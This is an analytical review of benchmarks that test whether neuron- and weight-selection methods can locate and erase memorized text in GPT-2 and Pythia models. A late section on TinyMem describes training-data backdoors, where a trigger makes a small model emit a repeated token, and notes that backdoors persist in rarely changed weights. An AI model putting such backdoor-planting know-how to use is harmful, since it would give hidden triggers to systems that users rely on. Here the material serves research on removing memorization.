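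Planting the sentence in ten times as many neurons, a ratio of 1 percent, makes the task harder. Hard Concrete's recall at $k = 1$ is then 49.5 percent on GPT-2 small and between 29.7 and 36.8 percent on the other three models. At $k = 5$ it still finds only 48.1 percent of the planted neurons in GPT2-XL. Activations has the weakest result in the benchmark, also on GPT2-XL. At $k = 1$ it finds 2.1 percent of the planted neurons, about twice what random choice would find.

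### What the percentages mean in neurons

A recall of 82.3 percent sounds as though Hard Concrete nearly solves the problem on Pythia-6.9B. Recall counts only the planted neurons that the method finds, however, and ignores how many others it picks along with them. The model has 524,288 neurons, so planting in 0.1 percent of them means about 524 neurons. Hard Concrete's results then work out as follows:

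| Share selected | Neurons selected | Planted neurons among them | Precision | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 524 | 243 | 46% | 0.5 neurons |
| 0.2% | 1,049 | 348 | 33% | 1 neuron |
| 0.5% | 2,621 | 431 | 16% | 2.6 neurons |

Hard Concrete's precision, the share of its selected neurons that were planted, is about 16 percent at $k = 0.5$. This is fairly close to the maximum of 20 percent, since the method must select five times as many neurons as were planted.

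The table also shows that the share of planted neurons falls quickly as more neurons are selected. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds 524 neurons, of which about 104 are planted. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 percent adds another 1,573, of which only about 84 are planted. That is still about fifty times better than chance, but finding the last 93 planted neurons would require selecting a great many others.

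Some of the neurons that a method selects outside the list may be general-purpose neurons from pretraining that the model also needs for the sentence. INJ gives no credit for them because it counts only the neurons the experimenters changed.

### The highest possible recall

No method could reach 100 percent at $k = 0.1$. The experimenters plant the sentence in neurons chosen at random across the whole model, so some layers contain more planted neurons than others, but a method must select the same number in every layer. If a layer of GPT-2 small contains five planted neurons and the method can select only three, it misses at least two. If a layer contains only one, at least two of the three selections are wrong.

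Chang and colleagues don't give the resulting ceiling, but it follows from the sizes of the layers. Let $X$ be the number of planted neurons in a layer, $\lambda$ its average, and $m$ the number of neurons that the method selects there. A perfect method finds $\min(X, m)$ of them, so the highest possible recall is

$$\frac{E[\min(X, m)]}{\lambda}$$

$X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare random event occurs. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so $\lambda$ is 3.07 and $m$ is 3. The chance that a layer contains no planted neuron is 4.6 percent. It is 14.2 percent for one, 21.9 percent for two, and 59.3 percent for three or more. A perfect method would therefore find on average

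$$1(0.142) + 2(0.219) + 3(0.593) \approx 2.36$$

planted neurons per layer out of 3.07, or 77 percent. The same calculation for the other models gives higher ceilings, because chance matters less when the numbers are larger:

| Model | Planted per layer, on average | Selected per layer | Highest possible recall | Best recall at $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3 | 77% | 58.9% (Slimming) |
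| GPT2-XL | 6.4 | 6 | 81% | 47.5% (Hard Concrete) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10.2 | 10 | 86% | 48.5% (Hard Concrete) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16.4 | 16 | 89% | 48.5% (Slimming) |

Slimming finds about three quarters of what it could find on GPT-2 small, but only a little over half on Pythia-6.9B. The ceiling on recall explains part of the apparent failure at $k = 0.1$ but almost none at the wider settings. On GPT-2 small, the ceiling rises to 98 percent at $k = 0.2$ and almost 100 percent at $k = 0.5$. The low recall of Zero-Out and integrated gradients on the larger models is therefore not just an effect of the ceiling.

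### How stable are the results?

One way to remove the ceiling is to rank all the model's neurons together instead of layer by layer. When Chang and colleagues tried this, recall mostly fell because the methods tend to select neurons in the bottom layers. Integrated gradients had the largest drop, from 29.7 to 6.0 percent on GPT2-XL at $k = 0.5$. On GPT-2 small, however, recall improved for Slimming and Zero-Out when the planting ratio was 0.1 percent. At the narrowest selection, it rose from 58.9 to 62.7 percent for Slimming and from 54.1 to 57.4 percent for Zero-Out.

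Chang and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods stays the same whichever ranking they use. This broadly holds for the gap between the two masks and the other methods, but not for the order of the masks themselves. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete falls from 82.3 to 55.8 percent at $k = 0.5$, behind Slimming at 64.3. Whether Hard Concrete is the best method on INJ therefore depends partly on whether neurons are selected layer by layer.

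Two further checks concern chance and sample size. In the first, Chang and colleagues planted the same sentences in new random sets of neurons. No method's recall changed significantly. In the second, they added definitions from 2022 and 2023, for a total of 328, and again got nearly the same numbers:

| Method | Original recall at $k = 0.5$ | New random neurons | 328 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
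| Hard Concrete | 93.7 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Slimming | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Activations | 51.5 | 52.7 | 52.7 |

These checks are reassuring, but both used only GPT-2 small with a planting ratio of 0.1 percent, the setting where most methods do best. Neither check covered the larger models, where the methods differ most. The standard errors for those models are small (at most about 1.3 points), so the choice of sentences and neurons probably doesn't matter much, but they don't measure how results would vary with other kinds of text.

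### Do all the planted neurons hold part of the sentence?

INJ treats every trained output vector as part of the right answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these vectors may contribute nothing. Training may have had more vectors available than necessary. If so, a method that correctly omits the idle ones gets a lower recall.

There is a good reason to expect idle neurons. The gradient that changes an output vector is

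$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_t}$$

where $o_t$ is the layer's output at position $t$. The activation $h_{i,t}$ appears as a factor. If a neuron is close to zero throughout the sentence, training gets almost no signal about how to change its output vector. Any change would hardly matter either, because the neuron adds $h_{i,t}v_i$ to the output and that product stays close to zero. Since the experimenters choose neurons at random, without looking at their activations, some of the chosen ones are likely to be inactive on the sentence they are supposed to hold.

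Training can also adjust far more numbers than it needs to store one sentence. An output vector in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, so even the smaller planting ratio lets training adjust about two million numbers for a single sentence, compared with about 28,000 in GPT-2 small. This difference might be one reason recall is highest on the smallest model, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

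Chang and colleagues reply by pointing to the smaller planting ratio. With a tenth as many vectors, the model has less freedom to leave some of them unused, so recall should rise if unused vectors had been lowering the scores. It does rise for every method, even though random selection does ten times worse. On GPT2-XL, for instance, Hard Concrete's recall when it selects as many neurons as were planted rises from 29.7 percent to 47.5 percent.

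The reply is sensible, but recall could also rise for another reason, which Chang and colleagues suggest themselves. Training stops at the same loss in both cases, so with fewer vectors each one has to change more, which makes it easier to detect. Both effects may contribute, and the experiment can't separate them. It also doesn't show that idle vectors are gone at 0.1 percent. The 93 planted neurons that Hard Concrete misses on Pythia-6.9B could be errors of the method or neurons that do nothing for the sentence. Resetting the missed vectors to their pretrained values would help settle this. If the model could still produce the definition, the method was right to leave them out.

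### Planting is not pretraining

Even if all the planted neurons contribute to recalling the sentence, INJ would still measure how well a method finds a sentence that entered the model in an unusual way. In pretraining, a model learns a passage alongside billions of other tokens, and every weight can change in response to it. INJ trains the model repeatedly on one sentence, changes only a few randomly chosen vectors, and does nothing to preserve the model's ability to handle other text.

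The experimenters also kept the attention layers fixed and planted all the vectors in feed-forward layers, so INJ can't test the assumption that memorized text is stored there.

These conditions probably make a planted sentence easier to find than a natural one, because the new information is confined to one neuron in a thousand and nothing else has overwritten it. Idle neurons lower the measured recall, and nobody has worked out how large either effect is. INJ is therefore safest to use for comparing methods with each other. If a method cannot find a planted sentence, there is little reason to trust it with a passage from pretraining, but high recall on INJ doesn't guarantee that it would find one.

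### Newer models with planted information

No one seems to have published a rerun of INJ on newer models. Chang and colleagues still list only the original four models in their public code. Several later studies have planted information in newer models, but for other purposes.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used a procedure close to INJ on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. They trained a random 10 percent of the output vectors on 400 questions and answers about invented authors. Then they tried to remove this knowledge with four unlearning methods, which retrain a model so that it no longer gives certain answers. Retraining the vectors where the knowledge was planted worked no better than retraining an equal number of others. They assumed a perfect localization method instead of testing real ones, so the experiment gives no recall figures. They say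 it's unclear whether their findings apply to models in which training updates all weights.

*LACUNA* (July 2026) is the closest successor to INJ and addresses one of its main weaknesses. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues trained OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the model's weights. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The model therefore had to learn the personal data while still learning general language. The assigned weights were individual parameters in both attention and feed-forward layers.

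Besides 5 percent, Boglioni and colleagues tried 1 and 2 percent, but at those levels neither model memorized the data to a usable degree. INJ uses only 0.1 percent, but it has to store just one sentence per copy of the model and doesn't have to protect it from other training. The difference suggests that INJ's tightly confined memories may be unusual, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the percentages to be directly comparable.

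*LACUNA* scores unlearning methods by whether they change the planted weights more than the others. It measures this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the email addresses in the 1B model, the best of three established methods reached 0.515, while a method given the right weights reached 0.915.

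This is a poor result for current unlearning methods, but it isn't evidence about Hard Concrete or the other four methods in INJ, which *LACUNA* does not include. Those methods would not fit the test without changes, because they rank whole neurons, while *LACUNA* assigns each group's data to a random 5 percent of the weights. An output vector of 4,096 weights would contain about 205 assigned to each group. Nearly every neuron would then hold a little of every group's data, so there would be no correct ranking.

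The best-looking score in this line of work comes from an easier task, because choosing between large sets of parameters is much coarser than picking out 524 neurons from half a million. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of parameters and reported an AUC of 0.981 for a method meant to identify where each fact went. The method pointed in the right direction for 17 of 18 pairs.

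A high AUC also does not imply a high recall in INJ's sense. Suppose a method ranked all the planted neurons of Pythia-6.9B below the top 1 percent but within the top 3 percent. Its AUC would be about 0.98, because a planted neuron would outrank about 98 percent of the others, but its recall at $k = 0.5$ would be zero.

### Known text in an unknown place

Another approach is to add chosen text to the pretraining data without controlling which weights store it. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They trained both models in a pair on the same 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text, but for one of them they also mixed in book passages, biographies and test questions as if these were ordinary documents. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08 percent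 of the training text.

This avoids the main objection to INJ, because the model memorized the passages during ordinary pretraining, in competition with everything else it was learning. Wei and colleagues note that memorization follows a different course in fine-tuning. They also trained six 1B models with the insertions included for only part of training. When the insertions were included only in the first quarter, the final model no longer had them memorized.

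*HUBBLE* sets the number of copies of each passage at random, so passages with different numbers of copies are otherwise alike on average, whereas with a passage from the open web, it's hard to know whether a model can continue it because the text appeared often in its training data or because the text is easy to predict. In the larger 8B model, a test based on the model's loss barely distinguishes passages from little-known books that appeared once from passages that never appeared (AUC 0.54), but it perfectly distinguishes those that appeared 256 times.

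Wei and colleagues suggest using the insertions to study whether knowledge is stored in particular parameters, and cite INJ as an example of such work. The passages with zero copies would make a good control, because a localization method always selects some neurons, even for a text that was not in the training data. Its selections for those passages would show which neurons it picks for any book passage. A method that finds memorization should pick different neurons for passages with 256 copies.

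*HUBBLE* cannot supply the list of neurons that makes INJ possible, because its insertions could change any weight in the model. Comparing the two models in a pair would not reveal where a text is stored, since small differences early in training can spread to all the weights. Experimenters know exactly which texts the model memorized and how often it saw them, but they can't calculate a localization method's recall. To test a method on these models, they would have to switch off the neurons it selects and check whether the model stops reproducing the passage.

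## Does switching off the chosen neurons erase a sequence learned in pretraining?

Chang and colleagues tested this with their DEL (for "deletion") benchmark, using passages that GPT2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B had memorized in ordinary pretraining. They also measured how much the ablation impaired each model on other memorized passages and on ordinary text, since an ablation that broke the whole model would erase the passage too.

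They preferred ablation to retraining because ablation can only remove what a neuron already contributes. Retraining can move a weight to any value, so it may suppress a passage by changing weights that had no part in storing it. If the passage disappears after ablation and the rest survives, the model at least needed those neurons to produce it.

### Collecting the passages

For the Pythia models, the experimenters drew 102,400 random sequences from the pretraining data. They used 32 tokens of each candidate as the prefix and the next 48 as the suffix, and applied four filters:

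1. With teacher forcing, the model must get at least 90 percent of the suffix tokens right, which means 44 of the 48.
2. With greedy decoding, its output must be within 20 characters of the true suffix.
3. The suffix must contain at least 16 different tokens. This removes text that is easy to continue because it repeats itself.
4. Of several near-duplicates, only the best-memorized one stays.

For the last filter, they listed every run of five tokens in each sequence. They then compared pairs of sequences using the Jaccard index, which is the number of different runs found in both sequences divided by the number found in either. They needed this step even though the developers of these Pythia models had already removed duplicates from the training data.

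Between 500 and 1,000 sequences (fewer than 1%) passed for each model, and the experimenters kept 505 at random. The examples they print are mostly boilerplate: a science writer's biographical note, a publisher's address, an appeal for donations, and the welcome message of a Pokémon fan forum.

The 20-character allowance lets in many passages that the model doesn't reproduce exactly. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) reused these sequences and counted only exact reproduction. By that standard, Pythia-6.9B had memorized 89 percent of its set, but Pythia-2.8B only 53 percent.

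Chang and colleagues needed a different approach for GPT2-XL because OpenAI never released its training data. The same filters found fewer than ten sequences in samples of public text, so they searched for likely candidates by hand. They collected 105, including 31 that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already published. The set contains 31 quotations from people and books, 11 ordered lists, 10 terms of use, 9 poems, 9 pieces of code, 7 sets of contact details, 5 web addresses and 23 other items, such as the digits of pi. They chose the boundary between prefix and suffix by trial and error, so that the model would reproduce the suffix well.

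The Pythia sets are a sample of what those models memorized, while the GPT2-XL set consists of texts that people thought to look for. So when a method does better on GPT2-XL than on Pythia, the difference in texts may explain the result as much as the difference in models.

Each Pythia model has 500 test sequences and GPT2-XL has 100, not counting the five sequences set aside for tuning. Before any neurons were switched off, the models got between 98.8 and 99.7 percent of the suffix tokens right.

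### Scoring an ablation

Each test sequence is the target once. The method scores all neurons for that sequence, and the experimenters ablate the top 0.1 or 0.5 percent in every layer except the bottom one, which is about 500 or 2,500 neurons on Pythia-6.9B. The other test sequences are the negative sequences, 499 for each Pythia target and 99 for each GPT2-XL target.

The main score is accuracy, the share of suffix tokens that the model gets right with teacher forcing:

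$$\text{acc}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat s_t = s_t]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. If $\text{acc}'$ is the accuracy after the ablation and $X$ is the test set, the two changes of interest are

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = \text{acc}'(x) - \text{acc}(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1}{|X|-1}\sum_{y \in X,\; y \neq x}\bigl(\text{acc}'(y) - \text{acc}(y)\bigr)$$

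The benchmark reports the drop on the target and the drop on the negatives, each averaged over all targets. A good method makes the first large and keeps the second close to zero.

The second score is the Levenshtein distance between the model's output and the true suffix, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "jumps" into "jumped" takes two edits. Accuracy counts a wrong token as one error whether it differs by a digit or a whole word, but in a text like the digits of pi, every character matters. Like accuracy, the distance uses the teacher-forced output, although the filter that selected the sequences used greedy decoding.

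The experimenters measured perplexity on ordinary text using 2,048 random 128-token passages from the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. On the same passages, the intact models have perplexities of 10.18 (GPT2-XL), 5.58 (Pythia-2.8B) and 5.24 (Pythia-6.9B).

A model that had never seen a passage would still guess many of its tokens correctly, such as the "of" in "the University of Sydney", so complete erasure would not bring accuracy down to zero. Eichin and colleagues found that, early in training, Pythia-1B predicted the right token more than 80 percent of the time on sequences it would later memorize, almost twice as often as on comparable sequences it never memorized. This suggests a rough baseline of somewhat above 40 percent for unmemorized text. DEL used a different model and different texts, but an ablation that lowers accuracy on a passage from 100 percent to around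 40 may have removed most of what the model had memorized.

### What the ablations did

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the loss on the target, and the second is the average loss on the negative sequences.

| Method | GPT2-XL, 0.1% | GPT2-XL, 0.5% | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% | Pythia-2.8B, 0.5% | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% | Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
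| Hard Concrete | 34.6 / 2.4 | 57.1 / 4.8 | 29.0 / 3.7 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 29.2 / 3.8 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 30.5 / 3.5 | 57.8 / 6.4 | 17.4 / 3.3 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 24.1 / 4.2 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 29.8 / 3.1 | 46.1 / 4.8 | 14.8 / 1.1 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 25.8 / 2.2 | 40.8 / 3.4 | 16.7 / 0.9 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 16.9 / 2.3 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 14.8 / 3.0 | 29.5 / 4.7 | 13.0 / 3.1 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 2.5 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
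| Random neurons | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Switching off random neurons barely reduces accuracy, and the loss is equal for the target and the negative sequences. Switching off the neurons chosen by any of the five methods reduces accuracy on the target 3 to 19 times as much as on the average negative sequence, depending on the method and the model. This is evidence of localization for sequences learned in ordinary pretraining rather than planted by researchers.

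The two learned masks, Hard Concrete and Slimming, erase the most. With 0.5 percent of the neurons off, Hard Concrete cuts Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on the target sequence by 57.7 points, to 42 percent, about the level of unmemorized text in the comparison above. The Levenshtein distance rises by 110 characters, for suffixes that average 167. Integrated gradients cuts accuracy by 32.3 points and leaves about two-thirds of the tokens intact. Chang and colleagues compared both masks with integrated gradients in six settings (three models, two ablation sizes). Hard Concrete lowered target accuracy significantly more in all six, and Slimming did so in all but Pythia-2.8B at 0.1 percent.

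The masks also do the most damage to other sequences, at least on the Pythia models. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete's 14.7-point drop amounts to 7 wrong tokens in the suffix of an average negative sequence. The ablation removes about 28 tokens from one passage but causes errors in about 3,500 tokens across the 499 others.

Most of this damage comes from the larger ablation. Switching off the first 500 or so neurons that Hard Concrete selects on Pythia-6.9B lowers the target's score by 29.2 points and the negatives' by 3.8. Switching off the next 2,000 lowers the target's score by another 28.5 points, but the negatives' by another 10.9. Further down the list, the method evidently picks up neurons that many memorized passages share.

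Ordinary text suffers too. The next table gives the rise in perplexity when 0.1 and 0.5 percent of the neurons are off:

| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.23 / 0.56 | 0.16 / 0.52 |
| Slimming | 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.58 |
| Zero-Out | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.35 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.37 |
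| Activations | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.45 |
| Random neurons | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete selects raises perplexity by about a tenth on both Pythia models but by only about a hundredth on GPT2-XL. A tenth would be a large increase for removing a single address from a model, and the increase would grow with every further address removed.

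### Is integrated gradients more selective?

Chang and colleagues conclude that the methods trade off erasing the target against preserving everything else, with the masks best at erasing and integrated gradients best at preserving. The first table seems to support this, since integrated gradients has the smallest loss on negatives of the five methods in every column.

But switching off random neurons causes an even smaller loss on the negatives, and it isn't selective, since it does nothing to the target either. Comparing methods at an equal number of neurons is flawed because a method that selects less important neurons will do less damage to both the target and the negatives. Someone who wants to remove a passage cares about how much else the model forgets, not how many neurons are switched off, so methods should be compared at equal forgetting of the target.

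The published numbers allow one such comparison. Hard Concrete at 0.1 percent and integrated gradients at 0.5 percent happen to erase similar amounts of the target:

| Model | Method and share ablated | Target: accuracy lost | Target: characters changed | Negatives: accuracy lost | Negatives: characters changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Hard Concrete, 0.1% | 34.6 | 42.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
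| GPT2-XL | Integrated gradients, 0.5% | 40.8 | 46.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Hard Concrete, 0.1% | 29.0 | 55.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Integrated gradients, 0.5% | 30.3 | 52.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Hard Concrete, 0.1% | 29.2 | 58.5 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Integrated gradients, 0.5% | 32.3 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 0.37 |

The order reverses on Pythia-6.9B, where Hard Concrete lowers performance on the negatives by 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 for integrated gradients, and also does less damage to performance on ordinary text. On Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients still does less damage to the negatives, with a drop of 2.1 points compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete. The order on GPT2-XL is the same as on Pythia-6.9B.

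The match isn't perfect, because integrated gradients erases slightly more of the target in all three pairs. A straight line between its results at 0.1 and 0.5 percent gives an estimate of what it would cost at exactly Hard Concrete's level of forgetting. On Pythia-6.9B, for instance, 29.2 points lie four-fifths of the way from 16.9 to 32.3, so the estimated loss on negatives is

$$2.3 + \frac{29.2 - 16.9}{32.3 - 16.9}\,(4.9 - 2.3) \approx 4.4$$

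The same calculation gives 2.9 on GPT2-XL and 2.0 on Pythia-2.8B. Hard Concrete's advantage shrinks to about half a point on the two models where it leads, and integrated gradients leads by 1.7 points on Pythia-2.8B. The half-point leads may not be real. If damage also grows faster than forgetting for integrated gradients, as it does for Hard Concrete, the true values for integrated gradients lie below the straight line. Chang and colleagues also give no standard errors for these averages, and they test significance only for the target.

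So integrated gradients is the more selective method on only one of the three models. On the other two, the methods are close, with Hard Concrete perhaps slightly ahead. The results also don't show what would happen with more thorough erasure, because integrated gradients never gets beyond 41 points at the sizes tested. A fair comparison would increase the number of neurons step by step for each method and plot the loss on negatives against the loss on the target.

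Some of the benchmark's other conclusions are better supported. On Pythia-2.8B at 0.1 percent, Slimming and integrated gradients erase about the same amount with the same number of neurons, but Slimming does more than three times as much damage to the negatives. Activations looks poor on any comparison. At 0.5 percent on Pythia-6.9B, it erases less of the target than Hard Concrete does at 0.1 percent and does twice as much damage to the negatives.

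Later work shows that the choice of settings can greatly change the results of a single method. Sakarvadia and colleagues used Hard Concrete to remove memorized text from Pythia-2.8B and cut exact reproduction from 53 to 9 percent, while perplexity on their test text rose from 22 to 32. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, also ran Hard Concrete on this model, but reproduction fell only from 53 to 45 percent, with perplexity practically unchanged at 21. Zhang and colleagues describe a larger pool of sequences for their main experiments, so the texts may account for part of the gap. But the results look like two points on the same trade-off, one with heavy ablation and one with light ablation, so neither is enough on its own to judge how selective Hard Concrete is.

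### Which other passages are lost?

Very different patterns can produce the same average loss on negatives. On GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete's average loss of 4.8 points at 0.5 percent could come from a small loss on all 99 negative sequences, or equally from a loss of 60 points on each of 8 sequences and none on the other 91.

Chang and colleagues used confusion matrices to check this. Each row is a target sequence whose neurons they ablated, each column is a sequence they then tested, and each cell shows the change in accuracy. With a perfect method, only the diagonal would be dark, because ablating a target's neurons would change accuracy on that target alone. They drew the matrices for GPT2-XL, whose sequences they had already sorted into categories, and put related sequences next to each other.

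The damage was concentrated among related texts. Erasing one mailing address also removed much of the model's accuracy on other addresses. Accuracy on poems, Shakespeare and the Bible fell together, and in the matrix for the whole test set this group also included quotations from other books and from famous people. Switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for the order of the zodiac signs also affected the model's recall of the order of the planets. The other localization methods gave similar patterns.

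Some of these pairings are easy to explain. Addresses share a format. The signs of the zodiac and the planets are both fixed lists of names, and they often appear in the same texts. For the quotations, Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous lines from different poems and books, so GPT2-XL may have been trained on text where they appear together. We can't tell from the matrices alone whether the methods fail to separate distinct neurons or the model really uses the same neurons for related passages.

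The pattern also raises doubts about what should count as damage. The filters remove sequences that share wording with the target, but not ones that share a subject or a source, so DEL counts forgetting the planets as damage when the zodiac is the target. Chang and colleagues call this debatable and say that it depends on the purpose of localization. A publisher who wants one poem removed has no claim on the others, so losing them is damage. A person who wants their address removed might welcome the loss of their neighbours' addresses too, but not the loss of a hospital's. DEL gives all negatives the same weight, so a method that damages only closely related texts can score as badly as one that damages unrelated texts at random, even though the first has found something specific.

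### One layer or many?

The benchmark spreads its ablations over nearly all layers. To test whether ablating neurons in a single layer would be enough, Chang and colleagues kept the number of neurons fixed and varied which layers they were in. In GPT2-XL, 0.1 percent of the neurons in each of 47 layers is about 300 neurons. They compared ablating these with ablating the 300 highest-scoring neurons in one layer (4.7 percent of that layer), and repeated this for every layer.

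Ablating 300 neurons spread across the model, chosen by their integrated gradients scores, lowered target accuracy by 25.8 points. Ablating the same number in a single layer lowered it less, except in the bottom layer. Zero-Out and Activations showed the same pattern. Even ablating about 1,500 neurons in one layer, nearly a quarter of the layer, had less effect than ablating 300 across the model, again except in the bottom layer. The researchers left the two mask methods out of this comparison because they would have had to train a new mask for each layer.

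They take this to mean that a memorized passage is distributed over many layers. The experiment rules out the simplest alternative, that one layer holds the whole passage, but it doesn't show that the passage is spread over all 47. If the model stored it in ten neighbouring layers, the spread-out ablation would hit the most important neurons in all ten, while a single-layer ablation would reach only one of those layers, and most of the 300 neurons it switched off would be low-ranking. Ablating groups of neighbouring layers would distinguish the two cases.

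Ablating neurons in the bottom layer badly damages the negative sequences as well as the target. Chang and colleagues suggest that this layer does basic processing that the model needs for any text. They never ablate it in the main benchmark, because a method could then get a high score on the target by disabling the model at its first step.

Excluding the bottom layer is sensible, but that layer may hold information about particular passages as well as performing general functions. Eichin and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, the learning of memorized sequences was strongest in the lowest layers. They faced a similar problem with the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens and feed into the bottom layer. Their scores ranked many embedding parameters at the top, but setting these to zero ruined the model's predictions on unmemorized text as fast as on memorized text,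 so they also excluded the embeddings.

### Zero as a replacement value, and the missing attention layers

Chang and colleagues list their reliance on setting activations to zero as a limitation, and mention two alternatives they did not try. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over other text. Path patching replaces the signal along only one connection between two components.

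*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 2 on almost any text and 2.1 on the target. Setting it to zero removes $2.1\,v_i$ from the layer's output, including a constant $2\,v_i$ that later layers receive with every text. Setting it to its mean removes only $0.1\,v_i$, the part particular to the target. Zero ablation would make this neuron look important for the target and would also damage the negatives. That could be one reason switching off the neurons selected by Activations does so much harm elsewhere, since that method favours neurons that are always active.

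How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters probably depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a grammar experiment that used both. For most models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance drops under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). The correlation was lowest for GPT-2, at 0.54, and GPT-2's average activations were often far from zero. If the same is true of the neurons in DEL, the GPT2-XL results are the most likely to change under mean ablation. The choice may matter less for Pythia, where Eichin and colleagues found that replacing influential parameters with their group's average removed memorization about as well as setting them to zero. However, they changed individual weights instead of neuron activations, so rerunning DEL with mean ablation would still be worthwhile.

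DEL also covers only neurons in feed-forward layers, so it can't credit a method for locating memorized sequences in attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro have since shown how much this leaves out in the same three models. They removed 729 of GPT2-XL's 1,200 attention heads, choosing ones the model did not need for ordinary text. Before the removal, the model continued 5,540 sequences exactly from a 32-token prefix. Afterwards, it continued only 473 of them exactly, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.08 to 9.16.

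## Does choosing single weights work better than choosing whole neurons?

Ablating one neuron in Pythia-6.9B disables 8,192 weights, half of which feed into the neuron and half of which make up its output vector. If only a few of these weights help the model reproduce a memorized sequence, the ablation removes the others unnecessarily. Selecting single weights could avoid this, but it means searching through 6.9 billion weights instead of half a million neurons.

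Sakarvadia and colleagues compared the five neuron methods from INJ and DEL with six methods that select weights, five of them new. They first tested the methods on very small models they had trained on deliberately altered data, then on Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B with the DEL sequences.

Their test is easier than DEL in one respect. They selected one set of neurons or weights for all the memorized sequences together, rather than a separate set for each, and measured damage only on ordinary data. A method can therefore do well in their comparison without distinguishing one memorized sequence from another.

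### Small models with altered training data

The small models form a collection called TinyMem. They have the same design as GPT-2, with 2 to 16 layers and between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. Some learn number sequences made by rules such as repeatedly adding 7 or multiplying by 7, and others learn Wikipedia text. The researchers ran about 103,000 removal experiments on these models, and estimate that the same number on Pythia would have taken ten times as much computing time.

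Some of the training sequences are altered in one of two ways. The first is noise, which raises or lowers each element by 1 with a small probability. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, **11**, 14, 16, 18, 20. The tester prompts the model with the unaltered beginning. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, a model that has learned the rule continues with 12, while a model that has memorized the altered sequence continues with 11. The errors are placed at random, so a model can only reproduce them from memory. With natural text, a good model might produce a predictable suffix without having memorized it.

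The second alteration is a backdoor, which replaces everything after a trigger with one repeated token. If the trigger is 10 and the token is 2, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2.

A backdoor only requires the model to learn a short rule, which is to repeat the token after the trigger, so it is not really a memorized sequence. In the number models, the researchers even test backdoors on sequences held out from training. The models learn the rule completely within five passes over the data, but they memorize noise much more gradually. The noise results are therefore better evidence about memorized text than the backdoor results are.

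In both cases, a sequence counts as memorized only if the model produces 50 tokens exactly as they appear in the altered version. For noise, the prompt is also 50 tokens long.

### How the six methods select weights

Durable adds up the gradients of the loss over all the memorized sequences, then removes the weights with the largest absolute totals in each layer. Durable-agg does the same but ranks all the model's weights together.

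The idea comes from research on backdoors, which last longer in weights that ordinary training rarely changes. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that memorized sequences are also stored in such weights. But the score uses only the gradients on memorized text, so it can't show whether training on ordinary text would change those weights too.

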